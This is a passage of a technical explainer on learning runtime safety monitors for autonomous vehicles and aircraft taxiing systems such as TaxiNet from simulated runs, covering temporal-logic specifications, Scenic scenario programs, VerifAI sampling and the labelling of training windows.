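# Learning runtime monitors for autonomous systems from simulated scenarios

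## What a runtime monitor does and why it may have to be learned

A runtime monitor is a program that reads an autonomous system's observations while the system operates, and raises an alarm when the system is breaking a safety requirement or is about to break one. The system might be a self-driving car or an aircraft that taxis by itself. Some monitors output only alarm or no alarm, while others output a number that estimates the danger. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, also counts the recovery mechanism as part of the technique, which is reasonable because an alarm protects people only if it triggers a response.

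Before deployment, engineers test the system in many situations, or analyse a mathematical model of it, to find out how it behaves in general. A monitor deals only with the run in progress. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes the same distinction: most formal verification happens offline, whereas monitoring happens while the system operates. Testing and monitoring can still inform each other. Tests reveal where a system fails, and a monitor can use that knowledge during operation, which is the idea behind learning monitors from simulated runs.

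Engineers can write runtime monitors for conventional machinery by hand. If they know the pressure at which a boiler bursts, a short program can check the gauge reading against that limit. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as well established and effective wherever engineers can measure the relevant states and formalise the hazards. They explain that it is hard to apply to neural networks that interpret camera images, because there is usually no simple second way to compute the network's output for comparison, and a rule about a neuron's activation means little to a safety engineer.

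### TaxiNet, a running example

TaxiNet is an experimental system designed to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Boeing developed it for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A handwritten controller converts these estimates into a steering angle.

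The network is fairly large, with 24 layers according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). The controller fits on one line. For a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second, *SAVER* (2024) gives it as

steering angle = −0.74 *p* − 0.44 *θ*

where *p* is the cross-track error in metres and *θ* the heading angle. Suppose the aircraft points straight down the runway but has drifted 2 metres to the positive side. With a correct estimate the formula gives −1.48, a turn back towards the line. If the network wrongly outputs 0, the controller does not steer at all and the drift remains. If it outputs −1, the formula gives +0.74 and the aircraft turns further away. The controller has done its job correctly in all three cases.

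Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype not intended for deployment. It is useful as a shared test case, and automated taxiing is under active development. Boeing (2025) attributes more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities to ground operations, including taxiing, and reports testing automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, with pilots on board. Boeing is also assessing a machine-learning taxi system with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). As in TaxiNet, a learned perception subsystem sends its output to a control subsystem, and pilots oversee the Boeing system.

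### Stating what counts as safe

A monitor needs a specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe behaviour over a run. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues built monitors for TaxiNet using a looser limit of 2.5 metres.

A specification of this kind applies to a trace, the time-ordered sequence of values from a run. Both groups write theirs in metric temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Let *d* be the distance from the centreline, whichever side the aircraft is on. The formula

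□ (*d* ≤ 2.5)

means that *d* is at most 2.5 metres at every moment of the run; the square stands for "always". Many of the test runs start with the aircraft well off the line, and such a run would fail at once. For these the researchers use a formula with a deadline:

◇[0,10] □ (*d* ≤ 2.5)

The diamond means "at some moment", here within the first ten seconds. So the aircraft has ten seconds to come within 2.5 metres and must stay there from then on.

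Either formula is simply true or false of a run. For most purposes engineers want more than that, since a run that stays 2 metres inside the limit differs a good deal from one that stays 5 centimetres inside. The robustness value supplies the missing number. It is positive when the run satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when the run violates it, and its size gives the margin. Take a short made-up trace with one reading per second:

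| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* (m) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Margin, 2.5 − *d* (m) | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

For "always within 2.5 metres", the robustness value is the smallest margin in the row, −0.4. The run violates the specification by 40 centimetres, since a single second beyond the limit is enough to violate it. Suppose the specification instead allows four seconds to get within 2.5 metres and then requires staying there until the run ends. For each second from 0 to 4, we take the smallest margin from that second to the end of the run, which gives −0.4 for seconds 0 to 3 and 0.2 for second 4. The robustness value is the largest of these, 0.2, because the formula requires only one starting second after which the run stays within the limit. The run therefore satisfies this specification by 20 centimetres.

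### The conditions nobody could list

The requirement can be stated in one line, but nobody could list beforehand the conditions under which TaxiNet fails to meet it. Torfah and colleagues see this as typical of autonomous systems, where engineers understand the requirements well but do not fully know the environments in which the system will satisfy them.

Fremont and colleagues tested the neural network TaxiNet in two rounds. The Berkeley researchers among them first tested a version from Boeing without knowing which images it had been trained on. They then learned the training parameters, trained their own version and repeated the experiments, with qualitatively the same results. The published figures come from this second round. The main test consisted of more than 4,000 runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, in daylight, with varying weather and starting positions. The aircraft came within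 1.5 metres of the centreline inside ten seconds and stayed there in only 55.2% of the runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, all of them succeeded, which showed that the network, not the controller, had caused the failures.

The causes became clear only in later analysis. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off near an intersection with another runway, where the markings disappear. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway is bright then and the network did very well at noon. The cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it as the day goes on. With shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations vanished.

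These conditions interact, which makes it hard to write the monitor by hand. At 8 a.m., TaxiNet performed much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, while at 2 p.m. the reverse was true. A rule such as "do not use the system under heavy cloud" would therefore help at 8 a.m. but do harm at 2 p.m.

Fremont and colleagues tried to repair the network by retraining it on images from a wider range of conditions, with extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway. This raised the success rate substantially, to 86%, but they note that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. Improving the network reduces the set of dangerous conditions, but it doesn't provide a way to detect whether the aircraft is currently in one of them.

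The conditions under which a system or component is meant to operate safely are usually called its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from the car industry, where it covers conditions such as road type, speed range and weather. In aviation, Torens and Gupta (2025) give the example of a component approved for use between 10 am and 2 pm, and list altitude, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geographic boundary as other possible limits. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects developers to set up monitoring that detects inputs outside the ODD. It adds that this may be fairly simple when the inputs are a few categories or a table of numbers, and much more complicated when they are images.

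But an ODD only states where a system is intended to work, and a network can fail inside it. If someone had declared "dry runway, clear sky, daytime" as the ODD of TaxiNet, it would have included the sunny afternoons on which the network failed. Dario and colleagues point to a more basic problem, that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the operating domain well enough to program for it. Monitors learned from simulation try to get around this by estimating, from evidence, the conditions under which the system has in fact met its specification.

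Among other data-driven monitors, Dario and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution monitors, which reject inputs unlike the training data, from monitors that try to detect inputs on which the particular network will go wrong. They note that an input's unfamiliarity only roughly predicts errors, because a network may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Network errors, in turn, only roughly predict danger. Torfah and colleagues observe that a small patch of skid marks may spoil TaxiNet's estimates briefly, after which the aircraft recovers, while a long stretch may send it off the runway. This is a good reason to judge runs by the specification for the whole aircraft rather than by the network's accuracy.

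### What the monitor can observe

A simulator provides the exact position of the aircraft at every moment, but the aircraft itself may have only an estimate. If that estimate comes from TaxiNet, a monitor that checks it against the 2.5 metre limit relies on the component it is meant to monitor. In the version of TaxiNet that *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* analyses, the aircraft can still leave the taxiway even though the outputs always lie in the safe range, so a simple range check on those outputs would never raise an alarm.

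In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) distinguish precisely between system variables, which describe the true state of the system and its surroundings, and observed variables, which the monitor receives. The specification refers to the system variables. Because of sensor noise, the same true history can produce different observed traces, and different true histories can produce the same trace. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues suggest weather and time of day as trustworthy observations, and advise that it might be better to leave out the camera images and the network's output, even though both are available at runtime.

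The choice of observed variables limits what a monitor can check, even before any learning starts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that engineers can verify some properties at design time that they cannot monitor at runtime. A monitor's validity also depends on how correctly its inputs represent the physical state.

It also determines whether learning is necessary. An aircraft with a second, independent and reliable source of position could use a handwritten monitor that checks the limit directly. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) took roughly this approach to the same taxiing problem, using several different monitors based on conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. The slides also question whether one can define monitors and a safe backup that are easier to verify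 than the learned component. Still, it would be strange to ignore a trustworthy measurement where one exists. The case for learning is strongest where there is no such measurement, or where the monitor has to warn before the position shows a problem.

For a warning in advance, the monitor has to estimate risk: the probability that the system violates the specification within the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the monitor must foresee a violation. Skurka and colleagues count the horizon in steps. If *h* is the number of steps, then

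risk = Pr(violation within the next *h* steps | the true history so far)

The true risk is conditioned on the true history, which the monitor does not have. So they define an ideal monitor as the one that, using only what it can observe, minimizes the average squared difference between its output and the true risk. By a standard result in statistics, this monitor outputs the average of the true risk over all histories that could have produced the observed trace, weighted by how probable each history is given that trace.

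As an invented example, suppose the observed trace amounts to "clear sky, 3 pm, taxiing for ten seconds". In three quarters of the cases with this trace, the aircraft is close to the centreline and the risk is 0.04. In the remaining quarter, it is already 2 metres off and the risk is 0.68. The ideal monitor outputs 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.20. This is the best estimate available from this trace, but it is too high for the aircraft near the centreline and far too low for the one 2 metres off. More training data would not fix this, because the monitor needs to observe another variable that separates the two situations.

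### False alarms, missed alarms and the switch

Acting on a risk estimate requires a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. A false alarm is one that no violation follows, and a missed alarm is a violation that no alarm preceded. In the example just given, a violation follows one time in five. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor stays silent and misses those violations. With a threshold of 0.1, it raises an alarm that is false four times in five. The monitor is ideal in both cases, so the threshold only determines which kind of error it makes.

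For an aircraft on a runway, a missed alarm is plainly worse than a false one. Torfah and colleagues still argue against monitors that err only on the side of caution, because these tend to raise so many alarms that people disregard them. They would accept errors of both kinds and count missed alarms more heavily. Collins Aerospace faces the same trade-off in its taxiing demonstration, whose stated aims are to keep the aircraft on the runway and to minimise unnecessary stops.

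What happens after an alarm depends on the architecture around the monitor. The basic one, widely used in avionics and robotics, is the Simplex architecture. In normal conditions, an advanced controller runs the system; it performs well, but its safety can't be guaranteed. A backup safe controller is usually less capable but has been verified to keep the system within its safety requirements. A decision module switches to the safe controller when the system is at risk and switches back when the risk has passed. In Torfah and colleagues' TaxiNet version, the advanced controller steers by the network's estimates, and the monitor is the decision module. The safe controller could stop the aircraft or call for a human; in their simulations, a simple mock controller imitated a human taking over. More elaborate designs choose among several controllers.

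The prediction horizon has to cover the time the safe controller needs to bring the aircraft out of danger. If stopping takes four seconds, an alarm two seconds before the violation comes too late, even if the prediction is correct. A much longer horizon makes prediction harder, because more can change in the meantime and current observations are less informative about the outcome. Even a verified safe controller therefore protects the aircraft only if the monitor hands over control early enough.

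Torfah and colleagues use their open-source toolkit VerifAI to learn such a monitor from simulation. They start with a scenario program, which defines a probability distribution over environments that differ in the time of day, the rain, and where on the runway the aircraft starts. A sampler draws concrete scenarios from this distribution, a simulator runs the system in each, and an evaluator checks every run against the specification. The runs are stored in a table, from which the engineers remove whatever the monitor could not observe in operation. They cut the remaining traces into short segments and label each segment by what happened within the prediction horizon after it. A learning algorithm then fits a monitor to the labelled segments. Further simulations can search for counterexamples, which are runs where the monitor gives the wrong verdict, and the engineers use these to refine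 the monitor before it starts switching between the two controllers.

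## Writing scenarios as programs and sampling them

To generate simulated runs, engineers can write a scenario program, which describes a family of sensible situations in a few lines. A computer can then draw as many examples from it as they need. Drawing every detail at random instead works badly because if a computer scatters a dozen cars over a map, some will stand sideways across the road and others will overlap, which is physically impossible. Writing out situations one at a time avoids this but produces too few of them.

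VerifAI describes scenarios in a probabilistic programming language called Scenic. Variables in Scenic can hold random quantities, so a program defines a probability distribution over scenarios. For example, one program of about twenty lines describes bumper-to-bumper traffic, and each sample from it is a different traffic jam. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) introduced the language in *Scenic*, where a program described only scenes, meaning arrangements of objects at one moment. An extended paper of the same name (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) added agents that act over time.

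### How a Scenic program defines a distribution

The simplest random quantity is a range, such as `Range(1, 5)`, which stands for a number between 1 and 5, with all values equally likely. A program can also choose from a list, with optional weights, or draw from a bell curve. Once the program has drawn a value, it keeps that value, so if *x* is a random number between 0 and 1, the point (*x*, *x*) always lies on the diagonal of a square. Programs can use this to link features, for example so that rain comes only with certain clouds.

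Much of the language deals with geometry. To describe a badly parked car, the programmer picks a random point on the visible part of the kerb, places a car half a metre from it, and turns the car 10 to 20 degrees away from the direction of the road. The position of the car's centre depends on the car's width, which depends on the model. Scenic works out the order in which to calculate these values and reports an error if the definitions are circular. Unspecified properties take default values, so a car with no further description stands at a random point on the road and faces the direction of traffic.

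Users can also set conditions that every scene must meet. Scenic imposes three by default: objects must lie inside the workspace, must not overlap, and must be visible from the reference object, usually the system under test. Users can add others with `require`. A requirement changes the distribution by removing the scenes that violate it. For example, if a program draws *x* uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires *x* > 0.5, *x* is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1 in the resulting scenes.

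A soft requirement has to hold only part of the time. With `require[0.9]`, Scenic enforces the condition with probability 0.9 and otherwise ignores it. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the condition will then hold with a probability of at least 0.9, but this depends on how the sampler treats failed attempts. Suppose the condition holds in 10% of unrestricted scenes. If the sampler randomly selects whether to enforce the condition once, and keeps that setting until it finds a valid scene, the condition holds in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91% of scenes. If it selects again at each attempt, then on average 900 of every 1,000 attempts enforce the condition, and 90 of those pass. The other 100 attempts all pass, and 10 of them satisfy the condition by chance. The condition therefore holds in 100 of the 190 accepted scenes, or 53%. The formal rules in the 2019 paper match the second calculation, because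 they discard failed runs and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Engineers who use a soft requirement to get enough examples of a rare condition should therefore count how many they got.

For scenarios that unfold over time, the program gives each agent a behaviour, a small program that selects actions such as braking or steering. At every time step, Scenic passes the selected actions to the simulator, which advances one step and returns the new state, and behaviours can react to that state. The program can also add an exception to an existing behaviour, for example to make a car that follows its lane brake hard whenever something comes within 5 metres. Each draw therefore gives a starting scene and a policy, a rule that selects the agents' actions from what has happened so far, rather than a set of fixed paths.

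Fremont and colleagues used such a program in the driving simulator CARLA to test a self-driving agent that turns right at an intersection while another car runs a red light. They varied the other car's speed, when the light changed and which intersection was used. Over 2,000 runs on each of two maps, the agent came within 5 metres of the other car about 21% of the time on one map and 17% on the other.

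### Rejection and pruning

Scenic samples scenes by rejection. It runs the program, checks all the requirements, and starts again if any fails. This gives exactly the distribution that the program defines. Sampling time depends on how often an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in fifty does, the sampler needs fifty on average, and if no scene can meet the requirements, it never stops. Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

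To reduce the number of attempts, Scenic first prunes the space by removing regions where no valid scene can exist. Suppose a car 2 metres wide has to fit on a road 10 metres wide. Its centre must be at least 1 metre from either edge, so the sampler can draw it from the middle 8 metres and avoid a fifth of the attempts, all of which would have failed. Scenic also prunes by direction. If two cars must be within 5 metres of each other and at an angle of 15 to 45 degrees, and both roughly follow the road, then only places near a suitable bend or junction qualify. Pruning doesn't change the distribution because it removes only positions that the sampler would have rejected. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, pruning sometimes cut the number of samples by a factor of 3 or more.

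Pruning saves more time when a requirement concerns the future. Checking whether two cars overlap takes almost no time. But Scenic has to run a simulation to check a requirement such as "the car must enter the intersection at some point", and it discards the run if the requirement fails. If the car has ten seconds to get there and can't exceed 15 metres per second, it must start within 150 metres of the intersection, so Scenic can rule out all other starting positions before simulating anything.

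### The TaxiNet program

The program for TaxiNet needs little of this. It contains one object, the aircraft, and has no behaviours and no requirements of its own. Torfah and colleagues print it in full, in a slightly updated form. It has sixteen lines, several of them comments, and sets six features:

| Feature | How the program draws it |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Uniformly between 6:00 and 18:00 local time |
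| Rain | None in two thirds of runs; otherwise uniformly between 25% and 100% |
| Clouds | Any of six types if dry; only types 3, 4 or 5 if it rains |
| Distance from the centreline | Uniformly up to 8 metres left or right |
| Distance down the runway | Uniformly between 0 and 2,000 metres |
| Heading | Uniformly up to 30 degrees left or right |

A single statement produces the last three rows:

`ego = Plane at Range(-8, 8) @ Range(0, 2000), facing Range(-30, 30) deg`

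The word `ego` marks the aircraft as the reference object. Fremont and colleagues chose these ranges so that the aircraft always starts on the runway, stays on it if it tracks the line properly, and can reach the centreline within ten seconds. A failure in one of these runs therefore can't be due to an impossible starting position. They set the lower limit for rain because X-Plane seemed to draw none below about 25%.

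Linking clouds to rain also changes how often each cloud type appears. Types 0, 1 and 2 appear only in dry runs, so each has a probability of 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9. Types 3, 4 and 5 can also appear in rainy runs, which adds 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and brings each to 2/9. These three types are the stormier half of a range that starts at clear, and together they appear in two thirds of all runs, although that figure isn't written in the program.

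In an invented example, the sampled scene has a clear sky at 14:20, no rain, and an aircraft 3 metres left of the centreline, 900 metres down the runway, pointing 10 degrees to the right. VerifAI sends these six values to a small program inside X-Plane, which sets the clock, the weather and the aircraft's position. TaxiNet then steers the aircraft for 30 seconds, while X-Plane renders the camera images and calculates the aircraft's movement. The images also include the aircraft's shadow, which X-Plane works out from the time and the weather, although no line of the program specifies it.

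### VerifAI's loop

VerifAI repeats this cycle for thousands of samples. The sampler draws points from a space of semantic features, which are meaningful parameters such as time of day and rain, rather than from a space of pixels (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). The results table records the evaluator's score for each run, usually the robustness value, and some samplers also use this score to choose the next point.

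The toolkit treats the simulator as a black box that takes a configuration and returns a trace, so engineers can connect any simulator that suits their system. Semantic features keep the search manageable, since the TaxiNet program has six of them while a camera image has a huge number of pixels. They also let people describe the situation behind any failure the search finds.

The table must hold more data for learning a monitor than for finding bugs. In the 2019 design by Dreossi and colleagues, its rows are counterexamples, because the aim was to explain failures. Fremont and colleagues recorded every TaxiNet run, safe or not, with its six sampled values and its robustness value. Learning a monitor requires safe runs as well as failures, so that the monitor can distinguish dangerous conditions from harmless ones. It also requires the trace of each run if the monitor is to respond to what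 happens after the start.

Simulation takes time. The main TaxiNet test consisted of more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, or over 33 hours of simulated taxiing. Later versions of VerifAI can run several simulations in parallel, as Torfah and colleagues explain in their tutorial slides, but the sampler's choice of points still matters.

### Even coverage or a search for failures

Samplers that ignore the results of earlier runs are called passive. The simplest draws at random from the program's distribution. Random points form clusters and leave gaps, so the Halton sampler instead uses a fixed sequence that fills the space evenly. For a single feature, the sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. Applied to the hours between 6:00 and 18:00, this gives 12:00, 9:00, 15:00, 7:30 and 13:30. After these five runs, every time in that range is within three hours of a tested one. For a second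 feature, the sampler divides the range into thirds instead of halves, so that the two features don't rise and fall together.

Fremont and colleagues used the Halton sampler to investigate the effect of the aircraft's shadow, because it covered the whole day with few runs. They also used it to choose images for retraining TaxiNet. With the network retrained on randomly sampled images, the aircraft met the specification in 82% of runs and left the runway in 3.9%. With the network retrained on Halton-sampled images, the figures were 83% and 0.6%. The fall in runway departures is large, but the comparison includes only one network of each kind and concerns retraining the network, not learning a monitor.

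Sampling evenly across all conditions puts few runs in any narrow combination of them. Two of TaxiNet's known weak spots are clear afternoons and the runway intersection. In the program, a clear sky has a probability of 1/9 and the hour from 2 to 3 p.m. has a probability of 1/12, so about 37 of 4,000 random runs start in those conditions. Only about three of those also start near the intersection, between 1,350 and 1,500 metres down the runway, which is too few to learn much from. The Halton sampler would spread its points more regularly but wouldn't place many more of them in such a small region. Regular coverage also requires many more runs as features are added, because dividing each of just six features into ten intervals gives a million combinations.

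Active samplers use earlier results to look for failures. The cross-entropy sampler starts with the program's distribution, draws a batch of runs, shifts the distribution towards those with the worst robustness values, and repeats with the new distribution. Bayesian optimisation maintains a statistical estimate of robustness across the whole parameter space and uses it to select the next point. To support active sampling, Fremont and colleagues extended Scenic so that a program can leave some parameters to an outside sampler. For instance, a program could draw the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution and let Bayesian optimisation choose the distance between them.

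Active search can be very effective. Dreossi and colleagues used it to vary a scene in which a self-driving car has to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. They found that the neural network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed. In the TaxiNet study, the researchers ran the cross-entropy sampler on a network they had already retrained. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler assigned about 79% probability to starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, around the intersection, where the original program assigned 10%. It assigned another 16% to the 200 metres before that, 5% to the first 200 metres of the runway, and about 1% in total to the rest. The network did perform worst in the three stretches with the most probability.

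The same numbers mean that a table of runs from this distribution contains almost no data on a 1,000-metre stretch of the runway, where a monitor also has to give sensible verdicts. The failures also resemble one another. Dreossi and colleagues describe passive samplers as suited to diverse data, and active samplers as efficient at producing similar counterexamples. Because active sampling makes failures more common than they are in the program, a monitor that learns from such data overestimates the risk unless engineers correct for the sampling.

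Retraining experiments suggest that hard cases help only in the right mixture. Fremont and colleagues further trained the TaxiNet network that met its specification in 82% of runs, using 20% more images. Ordinary images from the original program raised the figure to 85%. Images from the failure distribution found by the cross-entropy sampler left it at 82%, and images of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. In a different experiment, Fremont and colleagues replaced 5% of a car detector's training images with pictures in which one car partly hides another. On pictures of that kind, precision (the share of detections that are correct) rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, with no loss on the original kind of picture.

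None of these experiments trained a monitor, so they are only indirect evidence. Still, evenly spread runs seem the better starting point, because a monitor's training data must cover safe conditions as well as dangerous ones. Active sampling can then add runs where failures are rare, or search for the monitor's errors once it is trained.

### Programs compared with plain ranges

Engineers who test automated vehicles often classify scenarios by how precisely they describe a situation. A functional scenario describes it in words, such as "an aircraft taxis down a runway in daylight". A logical scenario lists the parameters and gives a range for each. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, so a simulator can run it.

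A Scenic program contains what a logical scenario contains, plus probabilities, links between parameters, requirements and behaviours. It can also start from a concrete case. Dreossi and colleagues based a program on a March 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit an autonomous car driving straight through an intersection. They varied the cars' starting positions to find out how early a warning from a "smart" intersection would have to arrive to prevent the collision.

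*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that VerifAI users can define the search space with either explicit parameter ranges or a Scenic program. Ranges are quicker to write and easier to check, and they suit the Halton sampler well. They would almost be enough for TaxiNet, since five of the six features could each have a range and the sixth, cloud type, could be chosen from a list of six.

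The exception is the weather. If clouds and rain varied independently, with rain anywhere from 0 to 100%, half of all runs would combine rain with clouds that don't produce it. In a quarter of the runs, the rain value would be below 25%, and the table would record rain that the camera images didn't show. A monitor could learn from those runs that light rain is harmless, even though the simulator had never rendered any. The slides by Torfah and colleagues show a shortened TaxiNet program for learning monitors that, as printed, has this weakness because it samples rain between 0 and 99% with no link to the clouds.

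Plain ranges are much less adequate for traffic, because separate ranges for the positions of twelve cars can't prevent the cars from overlapping or describe a driver who reacts to others. Other languages fill some of these gaps. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues compared Scenic with two languages for automated driving. Paracosm describes scenarios that react over time but has no probability distributions, while the Measurable Scenario Description Language has constraints and treats distributions as optional. A distribution isn't really optional for learning a monitor, since even sampling from plain ranges uses one, usually a uniform one with independent parameters, even if nobody wrote it down.

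### What a program leaves out

The data can't show the effect of a factor that neither the program nor the simulator varies. The TaxiNet program has no night, snow or other aircraft and covers a single runway, so a monitor that learns from its runs has no evidence about those conditions or about other runways. The aircraft's shadow is in the data only because X-Plane draws shadows, and the afternoon failures would not have appeared in a simulator that didn't.

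Engineers sometimes leave a factor out on purpose. Fremont and colleagues originally varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, but removed it after experiments showed that it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. That was sensible for their purpose, but neither a test with one added mark nor data from the published program, which omits the mark, can show whether the long stretches of skid marks that concern Torfah and colleagues are harmless.

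The range of starting positions can also exclude situations from the data. In the shortened program by Torfah and colleagues, every run starts at the beginning of the runway. One of TaxiNet's worst failures occurs at an intersection 1,450 metres further on, which an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would take almost five minutes to reach. If the runs end sooner, the data contain no example of that failure.

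The probabilities in a program are also assumptions about the world. Making it rain in one third of runs is convenient for testing but doesn't describe the weather at any particular airport. Where data exist, a program can use them instead. For example, Fremont and colleagues took the distribution of car colours in their road images from real statistics. The mixture of conditions affects the results. Their car detector had a precision of 83.1% on scenes with mixed times and weather, 85.7% on scenes at noon in sunshine, and 72.8% on scenes at midnight in the rain. Similarly, TaxiNet's success rate of 55.2% applies to the program's mixture of conditions, and a different mixture would give a different figure even if the simulator matched reality perfectly.

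How much these probabilities affect a monitor depends on what it can observe. If it observes rain, the share of rainy runs determines how many rainy examples it learns from, but doesn't change the correct risk estimate for rain. If it can't observe how well the aircraft is lined up at the start, its estimate averages over all the starting positions in the program. Half of those are more than 4 metres from the centreline, and Fremont and colleagues found that starting far from the line or at a sharp angle contributed to failures. A monitor that observes only the time and the weather would therefore overestimate the risk for an aircraft that enters the runway properly lined up.

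## Turning simulation runs into labelled examples

A simulator produces detailed records of thousands of runs, but a learning algorithm can't use them directly. It needs examples that pair something the monitor could have observed with the verdict it should have given. Torfah and colleagues produce these examples in three steps. Mapping reduces a run to what the system can observe in operation. Segmentation cuts the run into short windows and labels each by what happened next. Disambiguation deals with windows that look the same but have different labels.

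### Mapping a run to what the monitor can observe

The simplest mapping is a projection, which keeps some columns of the record and drops the others. It must drop the aircraft's true position if no onboard instrument measures it, and Torfah and colleagues prefer to drop unreliable data too, such as TaxiNet's estimates.

A mapping can also add columns using a filter, a function that keeps an estimate and updates it as observations arrive. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues suggest a value that summarises how the aircraft's heading has been changing. A filter needs some model of how the observations relate to the system's state. The model doesn't have to be precise, but a better one produces a better monitor.

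In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), the monitor receives only images, but the safety rules concern distances, velocities and clearances. A neural network therefore infers these quantities from the images, and the method uses the network's measured errors to calculate a lower bound on the safety margin.

Some researchers do include the outputs of learned components. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built a collision monitor for Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system, and tested it in the CARLA simulator. The monitor takes its inputs from the messages that Apollo's modules produce, which contain detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the planned path and the control commands. They used several modules because errors can spread from one to another and cause a crash while no single module looks abnormal.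 They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of dangerous moments detected. Adding the other modules' messages to those from perception raised the score only slightly in a highway scenario, from 28.3 to 30.1, and from 62.0 to 67.8 at an intersection. A monitor of this kind can learn only those perception errors that occur in the simulator.

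### Hidden truth in the labels but not in the inputs

Engineers may use the aircraft's true position to label runs, even though the monitor must not receive it as an input. They need labels only while training and testing the monitor, when the simulator can provide the true position. The monitor needs its inputs throughout operation, when there is no simulator.

Cheng and colleagues keep two records of each run for this reason. They use the first, which contains the true positions and speeds of all road users, only to calculate labels. The second contains Apollo's internal messages and supplies the inputs. *RoboMonitor* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots that handle objects. Its training data include the robot's state and actions, but in operation the monitor receives only the task instruction and camera images.

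Information leakage occurs when a monitor's training inputs include something it won't have in operation. If the inputs for a TaxiNet monitor included the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, the monitor would learn to raise an alarm when this distance approached 2.5 metres, and it would perform very well in simulation. On the aircraft, it would have to rely on TaxiNet's estimate of the distance instead and would miss the network's errors.

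Other leaks are harder to notice. About 69% of the starting positions in the TaxiNet program are more than 2.5 metres from the line, so violations are common in the first seconds of a run. A column for "seconds since the start" would predict them well in simulation but would be of little use for an aircraft that has been taxiing for five minutes. Smoothing a sensor signal can also leak information if each smoothed value uses later readings. The input window in *RoboMonitor* avoids this because it ends at the current image.

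In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) trained monitors for a simulated car that has to avoid a parked one. The thesis leaves absolute positions out of the inputs because a real car wouldn't have them. In its simplest scenario, the cars crash exactly when they share a lane, and one input column records whether they do. The learned decision tree checked only that column, and no crashes occurred with the monitor switched on. Cluitmans meant this as a proof of concept, but a perfect score in a more serious experiment should make engineers check whether an input column reveals the label.

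The simulator setup can leak information too. Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo's full perception on simulated sensor data, but they point out that some earlier tests of self-driving systems skipped perception and gave the rest of the system the true surroundings. With that setup, Apollo's messages would have contained perfect obstacle positions, and the monitor would have trained on them.

Engineers also have to split training and test data by run. Apollo's messages arrive 20 times a second, so neighbouring windows are almost identical. If engineers assigned windows at random, the test set would be full of near copies of training examples. Cheng and colleagues kept all the windows from a run in the same set.

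### Cutting runs into windows and labelling them

A window is a stretch of fixed length that can start anywhere in a run. Torfah and colleagues prefer windows to whole histories because a monitor trained on histories may depend too much on how the simulation started, or on events that no longer matter. For example, a small patch of skid marks from a minute ago should not affect the monitor's verdict now. The right length depends on the application. On the highway, Cheng and colleagues' monitor had an F1 score of 22.5 with one frame, 29.0 with three, 30.1 with five and 28.5 with seven. Five frames cover only a quarter of a second. If older events matter, a filter can preserve them, for instance by counting how long the aircraft has been driving over skid marks.

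The label of a window states whether a violation follows within the prediction horizon. Let *t* be the time at which the window ends, τ the time of the first violation in the run, and *H* the horizon. If the run contains no violation, τ is infinite. Cheng and colleagues define the label as

*y* = 1 if 0 < τ − *t* ≤ *H*, and *y* = 0 otherwise.

Here is an invented TaxiNet run with one step per second and a distance limit of 2.5 metres. The simulator supplies the distance, which is used only for labelling. The monitor observes whether the aircraft is on skid marks.

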